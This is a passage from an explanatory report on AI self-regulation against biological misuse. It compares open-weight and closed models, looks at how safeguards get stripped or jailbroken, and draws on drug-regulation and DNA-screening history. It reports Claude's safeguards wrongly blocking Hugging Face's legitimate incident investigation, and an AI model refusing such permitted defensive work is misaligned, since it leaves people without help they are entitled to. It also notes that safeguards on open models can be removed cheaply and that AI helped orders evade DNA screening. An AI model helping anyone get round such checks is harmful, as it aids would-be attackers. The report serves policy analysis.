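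But the cases also show that one firm's refusal can move demand elsewhere instead of ending it, though they don't show how often. In the earlier example of two firms, 80 per cent of blocked attackers switched, but nobody has a real figure. Anthropic is badly placed to produce one, because a careful firm that loses business to a rival mostly sees only the users who stay.

The whole account relies on Anthropic's own evidence. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly to protect them, so outsiders can't check its reading of the cases. It also competes with the makers of more permissive models and sells the kind of vetted access it recommends. But it disclosed several unflattering facts, including the operator's quick return and the hour of work Opus 5 did.

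### How far do open-weight models trail?

A rival company that hosts its own model can at least keep records and ban accounts, but the maker of an open-weight model can do neither once someone runs a copy on computers the maker doesn't control.

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by several months. Epoch AI put the average gap between January and May 2026 at four months. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

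How far open models trail the frontier depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. Earlier that year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

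There are fewer such measurements for biology. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says the open-weight models her team tested were "quite comparable" to frontier models. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. In CAISI's tests it answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

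Anthropic put safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. Two months later, an open-weight model from Alibaba scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability, though the margins of error overlap. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about eight points ahead of Opus 4, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't measure biological ability specifically. Still, if Anthropic was right that it couldn't rule out the danger from Opus 4, it would be hard to rule out the danger from some models that anyone can now download.

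A careful developer may speed up less careful ones just by having its model on the market. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of covertly training their models on Claude's answers, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Its own experiments suggest that copying a model's general reasoning can pass on dangerous biological ability even when the copied exchanges contain little biology. The safeguards don't pass to the new model. Anthropic is, however, making these accusations against its competitors.

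### What the makers test, and what they can't enforce

Most makers of open-weight models disclose little about how they test for misuse. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 and proposes four standards for testing models that anyone can alter. One family met all four, and most met none. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards.

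Reflection, an American company, has disclosed more. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from November, covers tests for biological and chemical weapons as well as attacks by outside testers. Across all kinds of harm, the model refused or steered away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

Such figures describe the model as released. Guerra's team found that removing safeguards from open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost". If someone discovers a jailbreak for Claude, Anthropic can strengthen its classifier within days, but Reflection can only publish a better version and hope that people use it. Open-weight models may also weaken other companies' safeguards, because attackers can study them to find flaws in similar closed models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

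A developer could instead leave the dangerous knowledge out of a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed texts about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the subject as models given only the usual protections after training.

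But the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). No tamper-resistant safeguard yet prevents this. Filtering might still hold back novices more than trained biologists, because novices may not know which paper to look for. Researchers have not directly tested how much worse a large model is at finding the right material itself when it lacks biological knowledge.

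In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Strict safeguards can drive away defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers that month, Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models.

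### Does caution still buy time?

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That is probably right about an attacker who needs only the abilities that leading models had last winter, but it is less convincing about someone who would benefit from the newest ones. The scientists in Anthropic's cases went to considerable trouble to use Claude when they could have downloaded an open-weight model, so they presumably thought the difference mattered.

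The benefit of the delay depends on how the danger grows. If models become dangerous at a particular level of ability, strict firms postpone that moment by perhaps half a year, and then the benefit ends. If the danger rises steadily with ability, attackers always use models about half a year old, and the caution keeps helping for as long as the gap lasts.

Large models are also hard to run in private. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few people own, so many users would have to rent computing from a company that could in principle monitor them. A would-be attacker who uses only a home computer must wait for smaller models to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

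Half a year is too short to settle much, since publishing the largest laboratory trial of novices took researchers about that long. The time would be more useful for strengthening defences that don't depend on the model. RAND recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and preparing to respond quickly to an attack and trace its source. Guerra notes that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and that model safeguards alone won't slow down a sophisticated state programme. Each month of delay helps if somebody is building these defences in the meantime, but an AI developer can't ensure that on its own.

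### When the model comes from abroad

A law could make every developer in a country meet the standard of the most careful one there, but it would not bind a company elsewhere whose model anyone can download. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, calls getting all relevant developers to use safe practices "the adoption problem". He wants compulsory testing in the United States but expects it to fall short without agreements between the major powers, because a dangerous model could come from outside American jurisdiction.

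Politicians in Washington have debated banning or restricting Chinese models. A ban might keep American businesses from using them, but it would hardly deter someone willing to commit mass murder from downloading one. Other countries may not want a ban. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Singapore's flagship model and two models funded by the Japanese government are built on Chinese ones.

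Chinese developers respond to pressure at home. In August 2026, Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). China's commerce ministry later proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker hacking abilities, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest model. None of these steps concerned biology, though Tencent's chief AI scientist said models would soon reach a harmful level there too.

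The Chinese government can reach developers that American law can't, and the American government can reach developers of open-weight models that Chinese law can't. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open-weight models are a promising subject for an agreement between the two countries, because researchers anywhere can check whether a released model meets a common standard. But a check after release comes too late to keep a dangerous model out of circulation, because everyone else can download the model as soon as inspectors can.

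## Have drug companies been careful without being made to?

AI developers have a short record, and no known biological attack has tested their safeguards. Drug companies have sold potentially lethal products for more than a century, at first under almost no rules and later under some of the strictest in any industry. When there were few rules, some companies sold poisons they had never tested. Drug companies have since been more careful than their regulator a few times, but by then they had to worry about regulators and courts.

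### Before the law required tests

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that southern customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Patients had safely taken the drug as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a deadly chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous, and Massengill then sent out 633 shipments.

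Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but no law required either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If its maker, Massengill, had called it a "solution", it would have broken no law.

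Massengill had started to recall the medicine before the FDA's inspectors arrived, but in its first telegrams it didn't tell salesmen, druggists and doctors that the medicine could kill. The company sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted. The American Medical Association, a private body, identified the poison and warned the public. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles and, with help from state and local officials, recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons.

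Competition explains little of this. The missing tests were cheap, and Massengill had a strong commercial reason not to poison its customers. Its owner said that nobody could have foreseen the deaths and that he felt no responsibility for them. A firm can be careless simply because nobody in it thinks to check, and a legal duty to test helps prevent that even when the firm's incentives are sound. There were other lapses besides the elixir. The FDA's commissioner pointed to dinitrophenol, which had killed and blinded patients, and to cinchophen, which had fatally damaged their livers.

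Bills to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had stalled in Congress against heavy resistance, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The disaster led Congress to pass one of them. From 1938 a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before marketing it, although it could start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA did not object.

### Thalidomide and the gap for experiments

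The 1938 law controlled drug sales but hardly restricted experiments on patients. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the application, thought there was too little evidence that the drug was safe and kept asking for more. Her team also wanted data from the American doctors already trying it out. Many had none, because Merrell had told them they "need not bother much about keeping records", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Merrell repeatedly visited and telephoned Kelsey to press for approval.

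Merrell didn't need approval to give thalidomide away. It distributed more than 2.5 million tablets, officially for trials, to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported in 1962 that people had thought only about 100 doctors had samples until Merrell disclosed the real number that year. EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* says that no earlier experimental drug in the US had gone to more than 200 doctors or 5,000 patients. If so, other companies had shown some restraint that the law didn't require, but nothing stopped one company from abandoning it.

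Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide, including 17 cases the FDA identified in the United States. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, counts ten babies whose mothers had taken American supplies of the drug in the first three months of pregnancy, so the FDA's figure may include women who got it abroad. Accounts also differ on how many of Merrell's patients were pregnant, from at least 207 in the Embryo Project Encyclopedia to 624 in Seidman's essay. Merrell acted fairly quickly once others had found the harm. In December 1961, within weeks of the first German reports linking the drug to birth defects, it warned American doctors not to give it to women who might be pregnant.

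Seidman attributes the American escape to luck and to a degree of dedication and courage that no system should count on. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove not only that a drug was safe but also, in well-controlled trials, that it worked. It also gave the FDA more control over experiments on people, required companies to report side effects promptly, and ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not act.

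The 1962 law also led to a review of older drugs, which gives some idea of how companies had behaved before it. Between 1938 and 1962, they had to show that new drugs were safe, but usually not that they worked. Panels of outside experts later examined about 3,400 products from those years and found only 12 per cent effective for everything their makers claimed. After considering more evidence and fighting some companies in court, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs from that period were ineffective. The agency had an interest in showing that its new powers were necessary, and it was applying a standard that companies hadn't had to meet when they developed these drugs. Still, a third is a large share, given that companies could have tested their drugs properly at any time.

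### When companies held back

In September 2020, many people feared that the companies racing to produce a covid-19 vaccine would give in to political pressure to release one too soon. The chief executives of nine of them, including AstraZeneca, Moderna and Pfizer, responded by jointly promising to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a vaccine had proved safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing. Dyer notes in *Covid-19* that seven drug company chiefs had published an open letter about political considerations a week earlier.

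The companies showed real restraint, at least on paper, because they promised more than American law required, which allows emergency use of a product that merely may be effective. Each of the nine gave up the chance to overtake the others by applying early, which was easier because the others gave it up too. Pfizer and Moderna kept their word and applied in November, after their large trials had produced results. Russia's government had approved a vaccine in August before completing such a trial, so public authorities are not always more careful than companies.

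But the companies took their standard from the regulator. Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge* describes the FDA's guidance on trials and promises studies that meet the requirements of "expert regulatory authorities such as FDA". The companies were defending an existing public rule against politicians who might weaken it, which is admirable but different from writing a rule of their own. They also had a commercial reason to defend it, since few people would take a vaccine they didn't trust. The pledge mentions public confidence as an aim.

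Companies also stopped vaccine trials that year without waiting for an order. AstraZeneca suspended one after a participant developed "a potentially unexplained illness", according to DW's *COVID vaccine producers pledge to stick to normal rules* (2020). Johnson & Johnson paused its own trial in October for a similar reason. Both were following safety procedures that they had set out before the trials began and that regulators expect. The FDA kept the American part of AstraZeneca's research on hold for about six weeks, whereas the British part restarted within days.

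Both sides can cite Merck's withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, which had brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003. Merck took the drug off the market in September 2004 because a trial had found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA hadn't ordered the withdrawal. A few months later a panel of the agency's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx back on sale, so Merck was arguably stricter than its regulator would have been.

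But Merck had seen a warning sign four years earlier. In a large trial it published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Nobody could rule this out, because no patients in the trial had taken a placebo, and Merck went on promoting the drug. The label didn't carry the finding until 2002. Because the evidence was ambiguous, Merck could choose the interpretation that let it keep selling Vioxx. Studies of biological uplift leave AI developers with a similar choice. The FDA also deserves criticism, since it knew about the trial and left Vioxx on the market.

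### Supplements and off-label prescribing

Dietary supplements in the US face much looser rules than medicines. Since 1994, companies have not had to show that most supplements are safe before selling them, and the FDA must show that a supplement is dangerous before banning it. Several companies sold ephedra, a herbal stimulant, for weight loss, and doctors linked it to heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The law at the time didn't require supplement makers to report serious harm. Metabolife, a leading seller, told the FDA that it knew of no serious side effects, but in 2002 it handed over thousands of customer complaints.

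The FDA proposed limits on ephedra in 1997 but didn't ban it until 2004, the year Merck withdrew Vioxx. Some businesses stopped selling ephedra sooner, including the retail chain GNC in 2003, when sellers faced lawsuits and bad publicity. The main difference between the two products is how much their makers had to learn about them. The trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx was testing whether the drug also prevented growths in the bowel. Merck needed trials like that to win approval for a new use. A supplement maker had no such reason to run a trial, so it had little chance of discovering that its product was harmful.

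Prescribing offers a more favourable comparison. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. The drug has passed safety tests, but nobody has had to prove to the FDA that it works for the new use. Tabarrok, in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing*, cites surveys from the 1990s in which 56 per cent of cancer patients and 81 per cent of AIDS patients had received at least one drug this way. Doctors cured stomach ulcers with antibiotics that the FDA had not approved for ulcers. A standard reference work recognised new drug uses an average of two and a half years before the FDA did.

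Tabarrok argues that if doctors can judge these uses through published research and professional debate, they could judge new drugs the same way. He accepts that they sometimes get it wrong. In the 1990s many prescribed two diet drugs together as "fen-phen", which the FDA had never approved as a combination. The Mayo Clinic reported 24 cases of heart-valve disease among women who took it, and one of the two drugs left the market in 1997. Tabarrok replies that the FDA could not test every combination doctors use, and that trying to would keep good treatments from patients.

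In his other example, the regulator failed as much as doctors did. The FDA approved the heart drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which researchers thought would prevent cardiac arrest. In 1989 a trial run by a public research institute, not by the manufacturers, found that the drugs caused cardiac arrests instead. About 800,000 people were then taking these or closely related drugs.

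Off-label prescribing is evidence more about doctors than about drug companies. Doctors have less to gain from a drug's sales than its maker does, and patients can sue them. The FDA has also tried for years to stop companies from promoting off-label uses, so doctors have made these choices partly shielded from companies' marketing. In AI, this looks more like trusted access for vetted biologists than like a developer setting its own safeguards.

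### Can a regulator be too careful?

Patients can die because a good drug arrives late, just as they can die from a bad drug, but those who die from the delay are much harder to identify. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how much the 1962 law had harmed patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a substance that nobody had marketed before) a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

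To estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the volume of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs that companies had already introduced. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 a year, close to the old average, so Peltzman attributed the entire fall to the law.

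Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, so he looked for signs that the law had screened out bad drugs in particular. Hospitals often buy through expert committees, and he reasoned that they would have avoided worthless drugs that ordinary doctors mistakenly prescribed. New drugs from 1960 to 1962 did start with a smaller share of hospital sales than of other sales, 5.6 per cent against 14.0 per cent. But by the fourth year, their share of hospital sales had risen to 11.8 per cent, against 13.6 per cent of other sales. Hospitals had apparently been slow to adopt the drugs, and there was little sign that they had judged them worthless.

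Ratings by the American Medical Association gave the law more support. Reading them in a deliberately harsh way, Peltzman counted 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960 to 1962 as possibly ineffective, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. But he calculated that patients had wasted little money on such drugs compared with what they gained from the good ones. Drugs that the ratings suggested were ineffective or poor value also lost about 13 per cent of their market share each year. He concluded that sellers of ineffective drugs already lost enough business that a regulator could improve little. He estimated that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

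This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's finding that a third of the drugs from 1938 to 1962 didn't work. Part of the explanation is that Peltzman counted only new substances, while the FDA's review also covered combinations of older drugs. Those combinations made up most of the other new products, and Peltzman conceded that the association was much more critical of them.

The paper also concerns drugs that don't work rather than drugs that kill. The market is a reasonable way to test effectiveness, because doctors can gradually learn that a pill is useless and stop prescribing it, but it is a bad way to find out that a pill causes birth defects. Seidman reports that Peltzman took up safety in a longer study and suggested that society would probably gain by accepting a higher risk of thalidomide-like disasters in return for faster breakthroughs. As Seidman says, that calculation was highly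 speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

Peltzman's estimate of the lost drugs has problems too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that he blamed the law for any drop in new drugs that his equation couldn't explain. But researchers might also have used up the easier discoveries, and safety tests had become more elaborate. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought this alone would have cut the number of adventurous new drugs, even if the FDA's entire staff had stopped working.

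Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had the same scientific knowledge and had been through the same scare but adopted milder rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth in the United States and about a third in Britain. After a fuller analysis, they estimated that the American law had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounts for somewhat more than a third of the total increase in cost. They chose assumptions likely to understate the law's effect, so the true figure could be higher. Peltzman had probably exaggerated, but strict regulation had made new drugs considerably more expensive to develop.

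Estimates of lives saved and lost are much shakier. Tabarrok quotes a 1985 calculation by Dale Gieringer that the FDA's extra strictness, compared with other countries, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade, while its delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. Gieringer urged caution about the data. Tabarrok also cites an estimate that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But its British maker withdrew it from general use in 1975 because it had damaged some patients' eyes, which makes American caution about it look better.

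Officials do have reasons to be too cautious. According to Seidman, an FDA commissioner said in the 1970s that Congress had held too many hearings attacking drug approvals to count, but that he could not find one about a failure to approve a drug. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, when a single distrustful official had the power to block them. It later admitted the problem and removed some bottlenecks. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that fund its reviewers, in return for commitments on how quickly it reviews drugs. A regulator can evidently correct its own excessive caution, but the FDA took decades to do so.

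### Too strict for some diseases, too lax for others

The FDA's standard can also be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. The agency conventionally accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck. Lowering that figure keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones, unless the trial gets bigger. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate the figure that would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases.

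In simplified form, the expected harm to minimise is *pαA* + (1 − *p*)*βR*. In the first term, *p* is the probability that the drug is useless, *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and *A* is the harm from approving it. In the second, *β* is the chance that a good drug fails the trial, and *R* is the harm from rejecting it. If patients are dying and have no other treatment, *R* is large compared with *A*, so it makes sense to accept a higher *α*.

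For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues find that the best limit on an ineffective drug's chance of approval is between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times what the FDA conventionally allows. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit is between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard is a little too lax. These results count against a uniform rule more than against regulation. A company that chose its own standard would do better only if it weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones as patients do, but a company earns money from approved drugs whether or not they work.

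### How much of the caution is private?

The most direct evidence comes from companies that sold the same kinds of drugs under different rules. According to Seidman, drug companies generally made more claims for their products and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where they faced fewer controls, than in the United States. They presumably knew as much about the drugs in both places. Seidman takes the difference as a sign that concern for reputation was too weak by itself to keep companies honest. The observation dates from the 1970s and concerns what companies said about their drugs, not how they tested them, but it is hard to explain if their openness in the United States was mainly voluntary.

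The rules also seem to have changed what companies knew about their drugs. The FDA says that after 1962 many companies set up rigorous research programmes with controlled trials for the first time. The agency is praising its own work, but the older drugs' poor results are consistent with its claim. A company that has run a proper trial can act on the results before anybody tells it to, as Merck eventually did, while even a well-meaning company may not know there is a problem if it hasn't run one.

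There is a respectable case that drug companies would have become more careful without new laws. Grabowski and colleagues mention an industry scientist's view that companies would have adopted many of the new safety tests anyway, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Lebergott's argument about thalidomide also implies that a company can learn from a catastrophe without a new law. That may well be true, but the catastrophe has to come first. And the fear of lawsuits comes from public institutions as much as the fear of regulators does. Other drug companies probably noticed when Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx.

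Courts can also push a company to do more than its regulator requires. American drug companies may strengthen the warning on a brand-name drug without waiting for FDA approval. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that a patient could sue a company for failing to strengthen a warning, even though the FDA had approved the label. Warnings that a company adds voluntarily may therefore owe much to the threat of lawsuits.

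Private certification could in principle replace some of this. Peltzman, a critic of the 1962 law, explained in a footnote why it might be scarce. An organisation that sells its evaluations to patients will struggle to stop other people from using them without paying. If it sells them to drug companies instead, people buying the drugs may doubt its verdicts. He raised the possibility that a public evaluator could solve this problem and so increase demand for new drugs, though his figures suggested that the law's burdens had outweighed any such benefit. The American Medical Association got round this problem in part by evaluating drugs for its own members. In 1937 it could warn doctors about the elixir, but it had no power to seize it.

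### What medicines can't settle about AI

When a drug is harmful, it mostly harms the people who take it. Those people can stop buying it, and they or their families can often sue. Drug companies therefore had stronger reasons to be careful than AI developers have with biological misuse, which would mostly harm people who are not their customers. Some drug companies were still careless. In this respect, the history of medicines probably makes self-regulation look better than it would be for AI.

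Also, once a trial has shown what a drug does to the human body, nobody tries to make the drug do something worse. Attackers do search for new ways to jailbreak AI models, so a model that passed every test in spring may be less safe by summer. An annual safety review might therefore be frequent enough for a drug but not for a chatbot.

Inspectors recovered almost all of the elixir that patients had not already drunk, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. The case for checking such a model before release is therefore stronger than it was for medicines.

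The hardest difference to overcome between drugs and AI is in the evidence. A drug trial can give thousands of people either the drug or a placebo and count the heart attacks. Studies of uplift can only measure substitutes for the real harm, and no trial will ever correct them by counting the harm itself. The FDA also relied on a substitute when it approved encainide and flecainide, and it learned that the drugs increased deaths only because a later trial counted them.

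The method that Isakov and colleagues apply to drugs can show which kind of error a standard for releasing AI models should do more to avoid. Wrongly releasing a model could do enormous harm by contributing to an epidemic, which is a reason to set a stricter standard than the FDA applies to a cancer drug. But models also help people develop medicines, so wrongly withholding one could lead to deaths as well. Setting a threshold would require estimates of both harms and of the chance that a given model is dangerous. Isakov and colleagues could draw on national statistics about the burden of each disease, but neither companies nor governments have comparable data for AI and biological weapons.

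## How well have DNA synthesis companies policed themselves?

Companies that make synthetic DNA are a closer precedent for AI developers than drug companies, because a virus built from mail-order DNA could kill people with no connection to the supplier. These companies compete with one another, nearly all their customers are honest scientists, and no American law has required them to screen what they sell. The biggest companies have screened orders for many years anyway, but many others apparently don't, and some of the industry's leaders now want Congress to require screening.

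### What screening involves

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence as text to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Before shipping, the supplier screens the order by checking who the customer is and using software to compare the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous germs and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert decides whether to fill the order, ask the customer more questions or refuse. The software does roughly what a classifier does for an AI model, and the customer check resembles trusted access.

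The cost of screening an order depends mostly on whether a person has to look at it. Good screening software is available free, but experts are expensive and false alarms take up their time. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, summarise comments made to the US government in 2020 that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short strands of DNA, because DNA kept getting cheaper while checks still needed expensive staff.

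A DNA synthesis company that doesn't screen orders doesn't have to pay experts to review them, ships sooner and loses no sales to screening, so it can undercut companies that do screen.

### How the industry set its own rules

Blue Heron Biotech, an American company, was one of the first to screen orders. It agreed to try out screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. He found that many companies didn't screen their orders, or didn't do so consistently. That summer Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for rules they could accept. They were alarmed by a 2004 law against making smallpox, which was worded so broadly that a company might help to commit a serious crime by filling an innocent order. The consortium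 worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious customers, but it relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed.

In 2009 competition nearly produced a weaker standard. A group of German firms had drafted a code of conduct that relied on human experts to interpret the software's results. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then announced a fully automatic check against a preselected list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the automatic check was worse than what many firms were already doing, and by September its backers had withdrawn it. In November both companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose rules also relied on human experts.

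A race to the bottom began, and the industry stopped it within months without a government order. But officials were already preparing their own guidance and released a draft eight days after the new consortium launched. The companies may have wanted to show that they could regulate themselves without a law.

Members of the IGSC promise to screen every gene order and every customer, to refuse and report suspicious orders, and to keep their screening records for eight years. Since 2017 they have also promised to sell DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories. The consortium has claimed that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-making capacity. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), they include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI, although China has no national policy on screening. The IGSC, a private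 body, was therefore able to bring in foreign companies that American officials had no power to command.

The US government published its final guidance in 2010 and left it voluntary, partly because officials thought guidance would be easier to update than a law. They then took 13 years to update it, while the IGSC issued new versions of its rules in 2017, 2020 and 2024. Some people in the industry thought the 2010 guidance was less strict than what companies were already doing. This is a strong example for defenders of self-regulation, because firms moved first and adapted faster than the government. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily.

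### The suppliers who stay outside

The voluntary system has worked less well among smaller suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, of which only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. This is consistent with the consortium's claim about its share of capacity, since hundreds of small suppliers could together make up the rest. Some of them may also screen without publicising it.

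Screening quality varies even among the companies that do it. Tests have found that many suppliers, some of them IGSC members, filled orders they should have stopped. The consortium called the best-known test misleading, because the suppliers knew the orders had links to prominent university laboratories, and it said its members had screened them correctly. But interviews with 18 suppliers, published in 2024, found that they differed in how sensitive their screening methods were and how closely they checked their own performance. The researchers blamed the lack of standardised oversight.

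Companies have also kept separate lists of dangerous sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that a customer might therefore try several suppliers, hoping that one won't flag the order. AI developers have the same problem, since a user whom one model refuses can try another.

To its credit, the industry also looks for gaps in its screening. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, reported that AI could help people get past some screening software. The team also helped to develop a patch, and when it tried again, the patched software missed only 3 per cent of the malicious orders. No regulator could have made the companies do this much sooner, but the patch doesn't help with suppliers that don't screen orders at all.

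### Washington tries to use its research budget

A 2024 White House framework required federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed its screening rules. Federal agencies were supposed to develop ways to test those suppliers, but hadn't done so when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025.

The framework's buying rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement, and to plan how to cover privately funded work too. They missed the deadlines for both. Before the replacement appeared, Epstein and colleagues found researchers confused about which rules still applied.

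The new policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes a much firmer system than the old one:

- Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and verify their customers.
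- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the software and the suppliers.
- New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

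According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time, with no guarantee of funding. The policy won't take full effect until October 2027, and a later president could change it.

Its main weakness is that it covers only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to use federal funds. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may screen everybody, but those with no federally funded customers have little reason to start screening.

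Companies were screening orders in the early 2000s, but officials took more than 20 years to produce a rule backed by inspections and penalties, and changes of president interrupted the work. That record makes it unclear whether public oversight would have done better.

### What the June 2026 letter asked for

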